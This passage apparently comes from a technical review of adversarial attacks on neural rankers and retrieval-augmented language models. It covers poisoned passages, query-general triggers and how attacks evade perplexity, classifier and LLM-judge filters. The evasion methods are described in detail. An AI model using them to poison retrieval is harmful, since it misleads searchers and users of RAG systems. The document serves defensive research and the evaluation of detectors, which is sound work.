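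The attacks lowered the score only slightly, from 0.392 to 0.360, because most of the doctored passages never ranked above the relevant one. Each query had about 2.9 doctored passages. The best detectors caught nearly all of them, but only about 0.42 of the passages they removed per query had ranked above the relevant one.

The table shows each detector's results at its threshold from the first task. The classifiers were trained on all three attacks, so this test includes no new types of attack.

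| Detector | Genuine passages discarded | Relevant passages discarded per query | MRR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.360 |
| Spamicity | 30.3% | 0.74 | 0.122 |
| Perplexity | 26.2% | 0.31 | 0.273 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 26.4% | 0.26 | 0.304 |
| BERT without the query | 4.3% | 0.05 | 0.379 |
| RoBERTa without the query | 1.6% | 0.02 | 0.384 |
| BERT with the query | 2.0% | 0.29 | 0.280 |
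| RoBERTa with the query | 0.8% | 0.13 | 0.345 |

Only the two classifiers that do not take the query as input improve the ranking. With a stricter threshold, which discards a passage only if the classifier's confidence is at least 99%, both reach about 0.385 and recover four-fifths of the loss caused by the attacks.

MS MARCO marks about one passage per query as relevant, so the middle two columns are roughly comparable. Perplexity and linguistic acceptability discard relevant passages at about the same rate as other genuine ones. Spamicity discards relevant passages more than twice as often as other genuine ones. This confirms that, as suspected earlier, it penalises good answers for using the query's words.

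BERT with the query discards only 2% of genuine passages but 0.29 relevant ones per query, nearly as many as the perplexity filter, which discards 26% of all passages. It is about 14 times as likely to discard a relevant passage as a typical genuine one. On single passages, adding the query had raised BERT's accuracy from 95.0% to 97.2% and RoBERTa's from 98.0% to 99.4%.

The contradiction comes from the training data. Every genuine passage ranked 51st or lower, so few were good matches for the query. Every doctored passage began as a similarly low-ranked passage and was altered so that the ranker scored it higher. In this data, a good match with the query is therefore a reliable sign of tampering, and a classifier that reads both the query and the passage can learn to use it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the detector ends up working like a relevance scorer. In a real results list, though,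 the passages that best match the query include the ones the searcher wants.

A stricter threshold reduced the damage but did not remove it. At 99% certainty, the two classifiers given the query reached 0.335 and 0.356, below the 0.360 that the attacked list scores with no filter. Adding relevant passages to the genuine examples in the training set might remove the correlation between relevance and tampering, but the study did not try this.

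MRR@10 also understates the harm a filter does, because discarding a genuine passage ranked above the relevant one improves the score, even though that passage may have been useful. For each query, the perplexity filter removed an average of 2.38 genuine passages from above the relevant one, and only 0.13 doctored ones. Its score would have been even lower if those genuine passages had stayed.

With thresholds chosen to protect the ranking, the other two untrained detectors failed the same way perplexity had, by discarding almost nothing. Spamicity's threshold was 0.66, close to the cut-off of about 0.65 that had worked best on web pages in 2008. At that setting, the detector caught none of the doctored passages.

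### How rare attacks defeat an accurate filter

The perplexity filter has nearly the same error rates on single passages and on lists, but it looks mediocre on single passages and very poor on lists because so few of the passages in a list are doctored.

If a share $\pi$ of the documents is doctored and a filter has a true positive rate $t$ and a false positive rate $f$, then the share of discarded documents that really are doctored is

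$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

If three of the 1,000 candidates in a list are doctored, $\pi$ is 0.003. The thresholds in the table above then give the following results.

| Detector | Genuine passages discarded | Doctored passages caught, out of 3 | Share of discarded passages that are doctored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 261 | 1.5 | 0.6% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 263 | 2.2 | 0.8% |
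| RoBERTa without the query | 16 | 2.9 | 15% |

Even RoBERTa, which classifies 98% of single passages correctly, discards five genuine passages for every doctored one. Few searchers would notice, since most of those 16 would have ranked far down the list. The owners of those pages might notice, because a discarded page no longer appears for that query.

Three doctored passages per list is also a high proportion, since it means that nearly every query in the benchmark is under attack by three methods at once. If only one list in 100 contained three doctored passages and the rest contained none, about one in 550 of the passages that RoBERTa discarded would be doctored. An operator checking those decisions by hand would hardly ever find a real attack, even though the classifier itself would be no worse.

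### Detectors since 2024

Later studies give little reason to think that detectors now generalise well to new attacks. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, a 2024 survey, still sorts detectors into much the same families, based on perplexity, unnatural language and training. Meanwhile, the attacks have improved. In the EMPRA study, the acceptability classifier flagged 69% of PRADA's passages but could hardly distinguish IDEM's and EMPRA's passages from unaltered ones. The grammar checker LanguageTool found an average of 2.2 errors in CRAFT's passages, the same as in the originals, compared with 8.5 in PRADA's.

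Both studies used checks that need no training on attacks, so they do not show whether a classifier trained on older attacks would recognise the newer ones. Such a test could use the 10,000 passages that Khosrojerdi, Bigdeli and colleagues released in *Datasets for Supervised Adversarial Attacks on Neural Rankers*, which contain inserted sentences from the kind of generator that supplied CRAFT's training data. In the half of the passages originally ranked between 51st and 100th, the inserted sentences raised mean perplexity only from 37.3 to 42.4 and lowered the acceptability score from 0.78 to 0.77.

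The closest later test of trained classifiers is *Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025). It studied two kinds of tampering. The first pastes the query or its keywords into an unrelated passage. The second pastes an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage, and aims to use that passage's relevance to get the sentence to the top of the results. Tamber and Lin trained two classifiers based on ModernBERT, a newer version of BERT, and varied only the source of the unrelated sentences in the training data. One classifier was trained with ordinary sentences from MS MARCO, and the other with sentences from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written and often hateful statements.

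On seven collections of passages, the classifier trained on ToxiGen missed at most 5.3% of ToxiGen sentences but between 12% and 26% of ordinary ones. The classifier trained on ordinary sentences generalized better, missing at most 2.2% of ToxiGen sentences on six collections and 12.7% on the seventh, which contains research papers about COVID-19. This may be because ordinary web sentences cover more subjects and styles.

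Detecting three-quarters or more of an unfamiliar kind of sentence is far better than the 12% or less that RoBERTa detected in 2023, but the test was also easier. Only the content of the inserted sentences was new, and they were inserted the same way as in training. They were also unrelated to the surrounding passages, whereas IDEM and CRAFT generate sentences that fit the passage.

Small changes in training had unexpected effects. Both classifiers had identical training on pasted queries, yet the one trained on ToxiGen missed 11.6% of them on a collection of scientific abstracts, while the other missed 0.3%. The ToxiGen classifier also wrongly flagged 12.6% of genuine passages from FiQA, a collection of financial questions and answers, compared with 3.2% for the other. Tamber and Lin suspect that it mistook the coarse language of online forums for injected insults.

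### Detectors that learn how the test was built

A detector can also score well by picking up a quirk of the test data. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) found this in defences for systems in which a language model answers from retrieved documents. The code for PoisonedRAG, the best-known attack on such systems, puts the target question at the front of every planted passage. Of 21 published evaluations of defences, at least eight used passages containing the question, and twelve did not report a false positive rate at the threshold they used.

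Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's passages and changed nothing else. The retriever still found 93% of the passages. But RAGuard, a filter that combines perplexity with similarity to the query, missed 76% of the planted passages, up from 19% with the question included. A GPT-2 perplexity filter, with its threshold at the 99th percentile of genuine text, missed all of them with or without the question.

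Length can be just as misleading. In one of the 21 evaluations, every genuine text was 100 words long and the planted ones had 119 to 162, so counting words separated them almost perfectly. Kumar and Sahaym's own detector had learned to catch every planted medical passage. When they padded these passages to a normal length with meaningless shuffled words, the detector missed 98.6% of them at its usual threshold.

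The detector still scored a random planted passage above a random genuine one 95% of the time. With a new threshold that allowed 5% false positives, it missed only 32% of planted passages. The padding had mainly shifted the scores relative to a fixed threshold. Reporting only how well the scores separate the two groups would have hidden the failure at that threshold, and an operator who did not know about the new attack would have had no reason to change it.

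Yu and colleagues found a similar weakness in a baseline for detecting manipulated product listings and web pages. Their attacks had a median length of 4,444 characters, compared with 1,240 for honest texts. A rule that flagged anything over 3,437 characters caught more than 80% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1.1%. When they shortened the attacks to an honest length, text length separated the two groups no better than chance. Their full detector, which relies mainly on a language-model judge, did not depend on length in this way. With its thresholds fixed, however, its detection rate across six other kinds of added text ranged from 0.8% to 100%.

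Attacks shortened to evade the length rule were much less effective. They put the attacker's listing in the top three in 17.5% to 19% of cases, compared with 51% at full length. A crude detector can therefore still be worth running if the easiest way to evade it weakens the attack.

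## Fluent triggers that must work for many queries (2023 to 2026)

Each attack in Chen and colleagues' benchmark alters a passage for one known query. But a hotel owner would rather appear in hundreds of searches about resorts, most of them with wording nobody can predict. A single trigger that works for all of these searches has to satisfy many conditions at once. Requiring fluency should make that harder, because only a small fraction of possible wordings are fluent.

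Suppose half of all fluent sentences about resorts would lift the hotel's page for any one query. If success on each query were independent, a quarter of the sentences would work for two queries and about one in a million would work for twenty. IDEM's 500 candidates would almost certainly include none that worked for all twenty. An unconstrained search faces the same odds, but it can try any string of tokens. In practice, queries on one subject overlap, so a sentence that works for one often works for others. Requiring fluency should therefore weaken a trigger most when the queries are very different from each other.

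### RELEVANT: one trigger for a group of similar queries

In *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked a BERT reranker using two sets of query groups. The first set has 200 groups of 20 similar queries, each with one query from MS MARCO and 19 picked at random from the 100 most similar queries in a public log of search clicks. The second set, for web pages from the ClueWeb09 collection, has 50 groups of about six queries each. The documents to promote ranked between 95th and 100th of 100 on average across the queries in their group.

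Their attack, RELEVANT, uses reinforcement learning. A small network picks one word at a time and learns from rewards that a surrogate ranker computes. One version writes a five-word trigger for the start of the document, and the other replaces 50 words with synonyms, as PRADA does. For each query $q$, the attack compares the document with an anchor one to ten places above it. If $\Delta_q$ is the document's relevance score minus the anchor's, the reward is

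$$R = \begin{cases} -\xi & \text{if } \min_q \Delta_q < 0,\\ \max_q \Delta_q + C & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\xi$ is a fixed penalty and $C$ is the naturalness constraint. For triggers, $C$ adds a language model's score to a next sentence prediction score, the two ingredients that PAT also uses. For synonyms, it measures how close the new document's meaning is to the original's. A trigger that falls short of its anchor on even one query gets the penalty however natural it sounds, so naturalness only affects the choice among words that already work for the whole group.

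The table compares RELEVANT with and without the constraint. A document counts as a success if it rose for every query in its group.

| Version and test set | Successes, constrained | Successes, unconstrained | Places gained, constrained | Places gained, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, MS MARCO | 48.6% | 55.8% | 36.7 | 39.2 |
| Trigger, ClueWeb09 | 70.0% | 75.3% | 32.1 | 36.2 |
| Synonyms, MS MARCO | 40.1% | 45.1% | 27.8 | 33.7 |
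| Synonyms, ClueWeb09 | 56.4% | 62.9% | 26.5 | 30.3 |

The constraint reduced RELEVANT's successes by 7% to 13%. PAT's constraints reduced its places in the top 100 by about half, even though each trigger had to work for only one query. At first sight, this is the opposite of what the argument about many queries implies.

The two figures measure different things, though. RELEVANT counts a rise of even one place as a success, and PAT's constraints had barely changed the share of passages that rose at all. A very small loss per query could also explain RELEVANT's result. If a document's rise on each of the 20 queries were independent, a drop in the chance of rising from 97.1% to 96.5% per query would lower the share that rose for all 20 from 55.8% to 48.6%.

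Top-ten results would be more informative, since fluency constraints had reduced top-ten success the most in earlier attacks. Liu and colleagues report these results only for the constrained versions. On MS MARCO, the trigger moved the document into the top ten for 6.5% of document-query pairs, and the synonyms did so for 1.5%.

The queries in each group were similar, which probably explains much of why sharing one trigger lost so little. In one example, the queries were all variations on "all inclusive resorts" and the document was a hotel page with an average rank of 98.5. RELEVANT added "all inclusive resort was" and improved the average rank to 18.3. PAT, adapted to the group, produced "inclusiveb resortrao taxi all", which reached 31.6. When 20 queries share a phrase, that phrase is already a fluent trigger for all of them. RELEVANT was also tested on the same queries it was trained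 on, so the results do not show how well its triggers would work on a new query about resorts.

### Spam detection for the group triggers

Liu and colleagues tested a spamicity detector rather than a perplexity filter. The detector flags more documents as its threshold falls. The table gives the share of MS MARCO documents it flagged. Term spamming means inserting words picked at random from the group's queries, or replacing part of the text with them.

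| Attack | Threshold 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELEVANT trigger | 38.3% | 20.8% | 12.2% | 6.4% |
| RELEVANT trigger, unconstrained | 54.5% | 30.2% | 16.9% | 9.7% |
| PAT | 46.2% | 25.3% | 14.5% | 8.0% |
| Term spamming, inserted | 80.2% | 56.3% | 35.9% | 24.7% |
| RELEVANT synonyms | 25.6% | 14.6% | 8.0% | 4.5% |
| RELEVANT synonyms, unconstrained | 46.0% | 24.6% | 14.6% | 9.0% |
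| PRADA | 50.5% | 30.5% | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Term spamming, overwritten | 97.1% | 88.9% | 78.3% | 67.6% |

The constraint lowered detection at every threshold, by nearly half for the synonyms, probably because it led the attack to add fewer query words. Better grammar cannot explain the drop, since spamicity ignores word order. The detection rate for untouched documents is again missing, and all four thresholds are lower than any in the PAT study.

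Grammarly also found 56 issues in the original documents, 63 with constrained triggers, 65 with PAT's triggers and 76 with unconstrained ones. Human annotators rated the constrained triggers as more natural.

A defence based on rank changes rather than wording weakened the attacks more. Liu and colleagues simulated a search engine that flags any document that jumps more than 20 places and retrains its ranker to push such documents down. After four rounds, the average gain from inserted query words had fallen from 32.6 places to 7.2. RELEVANT kept adapting to the retrained ranker and still gained 17.4 places, but its top-ten rate dropped from 6.5% to 0.8%.

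### GASLITE: passages for a whole concept

*GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) introduces GASLITE, an attack that adds new passages to a dense retriever's collection. These passages must be retrieved for queries the attacker has never seen. Each one opens with a fixed message, such as a negative remark about Harry Potter, followed by a 100-token trigger.

A dense retriever scores a passage $p$ by the dot product of its vector $E(p)$ with the query's vector. Adding up the scores over a sample $Q$ of queries gives

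$$\sum_{q\in Q} E(q)\cdot E(p) = |Q|\,\bar q \cdot E(p),$$

where $\bar q$ is the average of the query vectors. To raise the total, the attacker only has to bring the passage close to this average, and each step of the search takes the same time for one query as for a thousand. The search is a stronger relative of HotFlip. It averages the gradient over 50 random variations of the text to get a better estimate, then changes up to 20 tokens per step.

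The tests used MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages. For each of eight concepts, including Potter, mortgages and golf, half of the queries were used to design the trigger and the other half to test it. The table shows how often a planted passage reached the top ten for five of the nine retrievers tested. The MiniLM here is a dense retriever, not the reranker from the earlier sections.

| Retriever | One known query, 1 passage | One concept, 1 passage | One concept, 10 passages | Unrelated queries, 100 passages |
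|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Arctic | 100% | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| E5 | 100% | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| MiniLM | 100% | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| aMPNet | 100% | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% |

None of these runs required fluency, so the drop from left to right comes entirely from having to serve many queries. Part of the drop comes from testing on new queries, but a single passage on E5 reached the top ten for only 85% of even the Potter queries used to design it.

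Better wording would recover little of the loss. Ben-Tov and Sharif calculated how successful an attack would be if a passage's vector landed exactly on the average of the queries, whether or not any text could produce that vector. GASLITE already achieved most of that ideal success on every retriever. A single vector cannot be close to queries that lie far apart, but an attacker who adds more passages can use each one to cover a smaller cluster.

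### Adding a perplexity term

The plain triggers are gibberish and make up about four-fifths of the passage, so little genuine text dilutes them. For E5, Ben-Tov and Sharif list the passages' perplexity as about 9, which must be a logarithm. If it is a natural logarithm, the perplexity is about 8,700. They tested a filter that discarded only passages with higher perplexity than any genuine passage, and it still worked well against the plain attack.

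Their fluent variant maximises

$$\bar q \cdot E(p) - \alpha \log \mathrm{PPL}(p).$$

The attack measures perplexity with a copy of GPT-2 trained with the retriever's vocabulary, so that it can use gradients from both models. The search is also limited to the top 1% of GPT-2's predictions at each position, about 300 tokens. This limit resembles the 150-word shortlist that gave natural collisions much of their fluency.

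Raising $\alpha$ lowered perplexity and brought what they call a "moderate decline" in success. They chose 0.025, which put the passages near the average perplexity of genuine ones. At that weight, halving the perplexity offsets a loss of 0.017 in similarity, slightly more than the gap between the two best genuine passages for a query about a film cowboy's horse, which scored 0.905 and 0.889. Lowering perplexity from 8,700 to an ordinary 50 offsets a loss of about 0.13. For a single query on E5, a plain trigger raised similarity by 0.29, from 0.685 to 0.971, so nearly half of that gain could be lost in exchange for fluency.

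The fluent variant kept most of its success after filtering, as did two simpler variants. Ben-Tov and Sharif plot the success rates before and after filtering but don't state them, so it is hard to tell exactly how much fluency reduces success. One of the simpler variants used the shortlist without the perplexity term. The other had no fluency constraint and just cut the trigger to ten tokens, as in "So wizard tickets ideally ages Radcliffe trilogy typically 194 movies". A threshold lenient enough to pass every genuine passage will also pass a normal sentence followed by a few words of nonsense.

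The perplexity term produces text that is predictable but often senseless. One Potter passage includes the sentence "He is a fire lizard (Lionel rabbit)." A 30-token version is closer to ordinary prose and includes a claim that Will Smith has joined the cast.

### One query or many, at the same perplexity

Nobody has run the experiment needed to determine how much more a fluency constraint reduces a trigger's success when the trigger has to serve many queries. It would require running the same attack on the same retriever, once for a single query and once for a group, adjusting $\alpha$ until both sets of passages had the same perplexity, and comparing the success lost in each case. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested fluency only for concepts and only on E5. Liu and colleagues always attacked groups of queries and did not vary group size while holding naturalness constant.

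The closest counterpart for single queries is *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026), which reports fluent passages that reached the top ten for 84.6% of queries, at a mean perplexity of 32.4 compared with 28.4 for genuine text. This result is not directly comparable with E5's results for concepts, because almost everything else differs too. *SilentRetrieval* attacked Contriever, the easiest target in GASLITE's tests. Its attack also starts from the genuine passage that already ranks first for the query, edits it while keeping its perplexity below 50, and then appends a false claim. Much of the final passage's fluency and rank therefore comes from the genuine passage.

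There is still some reason to expect fluency to reduce a trigger's success more when it must work for many queries. On E5, a plain trigger for a single query scores well above the best genuine passage, with 0.976 against 0.905 in the example about the cowboy's horse. The attacker can therefore give up some similarity for fluency and still rank first. A passage written for a concept already misses the top ten on more than half of its queries, so it has no such margin on those, and giving up similarity is likely to push it out of the top ten on some of the others.

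### A filter on vector length

A filter can also check properties other than perplexity, such as the length of a passage's vector. Some dense retrievers, including Contriever, compare vectors by their dot product, which grows with both the vectors' length and how closely they align. A passage with a very long vector can therefore score highly for many queries at once, which helps an attacker who wants to cover a whole concept. On Contriever-MS, a version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO, one GASLITE passage scored 4.29 for the query about the cowboy's horse. The best genuine passage scored 1.97, and the query compared with itself scored only 2.36.

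A filter can discard passages whose vectors are longer than those of any genuine passage. Ben-Tov and Sharif adapted GASLITE to this filter as before, replacing the perplexity penalty with one on vector length. The attack's success fell sharply once the penalty pushed the vectors below a length of 2, close to that of the longest genuine vectors. Without the filter, GASLITE reached the top ten for more than 99% of new concept queries on this retriever.

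Evading this filter therefore seems to have weakened the attack more than evading the perplexity filter did, though the two tests used different retrievers. This is probably because the attack on Contriever-MS relied on long vectors, whereas gibberish was only a by-product of the search on E5. The defence has limited use because retrievers that compare vectors only by angle, such as E5, already ignore length.

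### Ten odd tokens in a collection of 50,000 documents

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Someone Hid It!*, turned the task around. Their attacker wants a document to disappear from search results, and knows neither the queries nor the retriever. They append ten tokens to the document, chosen on a surrogate model $g$ to solve

$$\min_{d'} \max_{X} \; \mathrm{sim}\big(g(d'), g(X)\big),$$

where $d'$ is the altered document and $X$ ranges over possible queries on its topic. A language model writes a handful of queries to start with. The attack then alternates between two steps: it rewrites the queries to bring them closer to the document, and changes the ten tokens to push the document away from the closest query. Hiding a document from a whole topic is a many-query problem like GASLITE's, with the sign reversed.

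The effect was modest. With a retriever built on Qwen1.5, the average share of relevant documents found in the top 50 fell from 44.2% to 37.5%. The drop was smaller for most other retrievers and almost zero for one built on Qwen3.

Li and colleagues placed no fluency constraint on the tokens. One attacked document, on biology, ends with programming terms such as "ArgumentOutOfRangeException" and "Javadoc". The added tokens raised the perplexity of every attacked document, but none exceeded the highest perplexity among the genuine documents in its collection, and only 2.7% to 11.4% exceeded the 100th highest.

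The collections hold between 50,000 and 62,000 documents, so discarding everything above that 100th place would give a false positive rate of about 0.2%. At that rate, the filter would catch at most about 11% of altered documents. If an attacker had altered only one document, the filter would discard 100 genuine ones and most likely still miss it.

Dilution and the size of the collection both make triggers harder for the filter to detect. For example, a 120-token document at 3.5 nats per token has a perplexity of 33. Adding ten tokens at 12 nats each, far stranger than the trigger in the first worked example, raises it to 64. That is a large increase for one document, but it does not stand out among 50,000, because a collection that large is bound to contain tables, code and badly extracted text that score much higher. More varied collections have higher maximum perplexities, so a threshold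 that spares all genuine text leaves more room for triggers. GASLITE's plain passages exceeded such a threshold because they were mostly trigger.

A search engine that stores earlier versions of its documents could look for a sudden rise in perplexity instead. All the altered documents would show one, but so would many honest edits, and Li and colleagues did not measure how many. Scoring short windows would also reduce the dilution. Discarding a flagged document would complete the attack, so the operator would have to remove the added tokens or restore the earlier version.

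Li and colleagues also ran a small test of the attack in its usual direction. They picked one economics document at random and used the reversed method, without a fluency constraint, to promote it for all queries in its collection. The share of queries for which the document reached the top 50 rose from 0.2% to 0.6%.

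## Low perplexity, readable text and language models as judges (2024 to 2026)

Text can have low perplexity and still be obvious nonsense. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024) showed this in *Adversarial Decoding* by adapting BEAST, originally an attack on chatbots, to dense retrieval. BEAST builds a text token by token from continuations to which a language model assigns high probability. To get a document retrieved for queries about Xbox, it generated sentences such as "Can I Xbox Xbox my controller to Xbox One?" The whole trigger contains "Xbox" 11 times, and each repetition makes the next one easier for a language model to predict.

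*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* produced fluent nonsense with a different method. Its attack slightly alters the vector representation of a document that ranks first, and a second model then turns the result back into text that shares few words with the original. On six collections, the mean perplexity of these documents was between 159 and 522, compared with 6,000 to 59,000 for HotFlip's. On Quora questions, which are short and hard to predict, a perplexity filter was poor at distinguishing them from the genuine top results. But GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, classified at least 94% of the documents on every collection as not answering the query.

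HotFlip put more of its documents into the top ten on all six collections, while the more fluent attack did better in the top 50 on four of them. The more fluent attack again falls short mostly at the top of the list, although the two methods differ in more than fluency.

### Asking a language model whether a text is readable

Zhang and colleagues' filter prompts GPT-4o with a document, the question "Is this text readable?" and a request for a score between 0 and 5. They compared it with a perplexity filter that uses Llama 2. For each attack, they set each filter's threshold to catch 80% of the planted documents, then measured the share of genuine MS MARCO passages that each filter discarded.

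| Filter | Against BEAST | Against adversarial decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 13.3% | 16.7% |
| Readability | 0.0% | 63.3% |

Zhang and colleagues designed their own attack, adversarial decoding, to pass the readability filter. The filter works very well against BEAST, which ignores readability, but is useless against adversarial decoding. The perplexity filter's performance varies much less between the two attacks, and it detects adversarial decoding far better than the readability filter does. A perplexity threshold that catches 80% of the documents from adversarial decoding would also catch at least 80% of BEAST's, because a more lenient threshold is enough to catch 80% of BEAST's.

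Neither perplexity result is good enough for a search engine. Wrongly rejecting 13.3% of genuine passages is slightly worse than the 10.9% that a GPT-2 filter rejected in 2020 when it caught 80% of natural collisions. All four rates in the table are multiples of 1/30, so the sample may have been very small. If it was 30 passages, 13.3% and 16.7% differ by only one passage, and the 0% result would be compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 10%. The 63.3% is too large to be due to chance.

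The scoring scale may also have made that figure worse. If GPT-4o scores in whole numbers, the threshold can move only one point at a time. When many planted and genuine passages get the same score, the filter has to keep or discard them all.

### Adversarial decoding

Adversarial decoding adds a readability score to a beam search like BEAST's. The attack uses Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to find the ten most likely next tokens for each of 30 partial triggers. It then scores the 300 candidates, keeps the best 30 and repeats until the trigger is 30 tokens long.

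GPT-4o's marks out of five are too coarse to guide this search, since most single tokens would not change them. The attack therefore asks Llama 3.1 whether the text so far is readable and looks at the raw scores, called logits, that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as its answer:

$$s_{\text{read}} = \frac{z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}}{z_{\text{yes}} + z_{\text{no}}}.$$

With logits of 21 for "Yes" and 19 for "No", the score is 0.05. Converting the same logits to probabilities would make "Yes" about seven times as likely as "No", and a small change in either logit would change that ratio sharply. Zhang and colleagues found that such abrupt changes made the search less effective.

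The second part of the objective is the average similarity between the document and the target queries,

$$s_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \cos\big(E(q),\, E(p \oplus a)\big),$$

where $Q$ is the set of queries, $E$ gives a text's vector and $p \oplus a$ is the attacker's fixed message $p$ followed by the trigger $a$. The attacker has to be able to obtain vectors from the retriever but needs neither its parameters nor access to the model that runs the filter. One document takes less than two minutes on a single graphics card.

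The attack stops rewarding readability once the score exceeds 0.05, so the search can then focus on similarity. To interpret the score, Zhang and colleagues generated texts at different levels and had GPT-4o rate them. The average rating rose from 0.30 at a score of −0.15 to 2.10 at 0.05 and 3.55 at 0.15, so 0.05 is a modest standard. Human raters gave higher ratings at every level. For Xbox, the attack produced "Can I get my controller and play Xbox games?" and used the brand name four times in the trigger instead of 11.

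### What readability costs in retrieval

BEAST and adversarial decoding both produce low-perplexity text, so comparing them shows how much less effective an attack becomes when its text must also be readable. The test used ten brand names, including Xbox, Netflix and PayPal, with 20 queries for each. Because queries about one brand can be far apart, the attack sorted each brand's queries into three clusters and planted a document for each cluster. The table shows how often a planted document reached each part of the results. GTE-Qwen is a newer and stronger retriever than Contriever.

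| Retriever | Attack | First place | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | BEAST | 24.0% | 43.0% | 53.0% | 67.0% |
| Contriever | Adversarial decoding | 18.4% | 36.0% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Contriever | GPT-4o, prompted once | 2.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| GTE-Qwen | BEAST | 7.0% | 15.0% | 24.0% | 41.0% |
| GTE-Qwen | Adversarial decoding | 7.0% | 14.5% | 23.5% | 41.0% |

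Requiring readable text reduced the attack's first-place rankings on Contriever by almost a quarter, but its top-ten placements by only 9%. On GTE-Qwen, the requirement barely weakened the attack. This is probably partly because every query in a group contains the same brand name, which a readable sentence about that brand will also contain. The requirement might weaken the attack more for queries that share a subject but few words.

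Passages that GPT-4o wrote when asked to use the brand name many times reached Contriever's top ten for only 8% of queries. The search for similarity therefore accounts for most of the attack's success.

In a second test, Zhang and colleagues appended triggers to 20 existing articles containing misinformation. They designed each trigger using ten queries about the article's topic and tested it on ten others. With the triggers, the articles reached the top ten for 39.0% of the new queries on Contriever, up from 8.5%, and for 48.5% on GTE-Qwen, up from 18.0%. A trigger made for one retriever did not work well on others, so these rates apply only if the attacker can query the retriever under attack.

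### Perplexity filters against text written by language models

Many attackers now let a language model write the whole document, so the text is usually fluent. *MIRAGE* (2025) measured log perplexity with an open Qwen3 model and found a median of about 1.0 for both its own documents and genuine ones. The median for GCG, a gradient-based search related to HotFlip, was close to 5.0, which makes its text easy to filter. *MIRAGE* also matches the style of genuine documents, and GPT-4o mini tended to classify its documents as safe when asked to separate poisoned documents from genuine ones.

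Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, also found that a perplexity filter, using GPT-2, detected gradient-based triggers but could not distinguish genuine documents from those with a pasted query or those written by their own attack, AdvRAGgen. AdvRAGgen trains a language model to paraphrase the attacker's document so that it keeps its meaning and moves closer to the query's vector. Training also penalises long overlaps with the query's wording, to stop the model from learning simply to paste the query in.

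Their defences therefore examine the document's vector instead of its wording. RAGMask hides a few tokens at a time in each retrieved document. If hiding them lowers the document's similarity to the query by more than a set amount, RAGMask removes those tokens and ranks the document again. This can work on a fluent trigger, but a sentence that answers the query may also account for much of the similarity. RAGPart splits each document into fragments and averages their vectors in different combinations, which dilutes the effect of a trigger confined to one fragment. Both defences reduced the attacks' success in the tests.

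The most detailed perplexity results come from DEJA, the attack in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, which uses documents that make a question-answering system give vague answers. Each document consists of the query, a passage that introduces the subject and a passage that casts doubt on any definite answer. A language model writes both passages and revises the second over several rounds. No step of the attack optimises perplexity.

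The study reports the filter's performance as AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of planted documents caught against the share of genuine ones discarded as the threshold changes. It equals the rate given earlier, the chance that a planted document has higher perplexity than a genuine one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The study measured perplexity with Llama 2 and used passages returned by the retriever as the genuine documents.

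| Collection | AUC | Mean perplexity, genuine | Mean perplexity, planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general) | 0.548 | 29.0 | 12.2 |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 0.760 | 13.3 | 13.1 |
| FiQA (finance) | 0.197 | 20.1 | 11.4 |

An AUC below 0.5, as on FiQA, means that the planted text is usually the more fluent of the two.

Mean perplexity alone would be misleading. On Natural Questions, the genuine passages have more than twice the mean perplexity of the planted ones, yet the AUC is slightly above 0.5. A few genuine passages with extremely high perplexity raise the mean, and the standard deviation is 101 for genuine passages, compared with 2.1 for planted ones. On HotpotQA, the two means are almost equal, but the planted passage has the higher perplexity in three-quarters of pairs.

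Because the perplexities of DEJA's planted documents vary so little, the AUC also roughly indicates how many genuine passages a perplexity filter would discard. On Natural Questions, a filter that removed everything above the planted documents' typical perplexity of 12 would catch about half of them and discard about 45% of genuine passages. On FiQA, such a filter would discard about 80% of genuine passages.

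Reversing the rule on FiQA, so that the filter discards text with low perplexity, would raise the AUC to 0.803. But catching half of the planted documents would still mean discarding about 20% of the genuine passages. These would be the ones written in the clearest and most conventional prose, and the retriever had already selected them as relevant. The reversed rule would do worse than guessing on the other two collections, and an attacker could easily evade it by adding a few unusual words to raise the perplexity.

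Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, also found that repetition lowers perplexity. In their test, it fell below the perplexity of genuine documents.

### Perplexity as a training reward

Attackers can also make low perplexity part of a language model's training. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, trained a small Qwen3 model to write short texts that make a question-answering system repeat a false answer. The model writes several texts for each question, receives a reward for each and learns to favour the better ones. The reward includes terms for similarity to the question, for success in producing the false answer and for working on paraphrased questions. The fluency term is simply the text's perplexity with a minus sign:

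$$R_{\text{ppl}}(p) = -\mathrm{PPL}(p).$$

GASLITE's fluent variant penalised the logarithm of perplexity, so halving perplexity earned the same reward from any starting point. Hu and colleagues' reward is linear in perplexity, so a fall from 1,000 to 980 earns as much as one from 40 to 20. They also rescale each term by the lowest and highest values seen before training starts. If those were 10 and 1,000, the fall from 40 to 20 would cover only about 2% of the term's range. The reward should therefore be good at removing gibberish but give little incentive to improve text that is already reasonably fluent.

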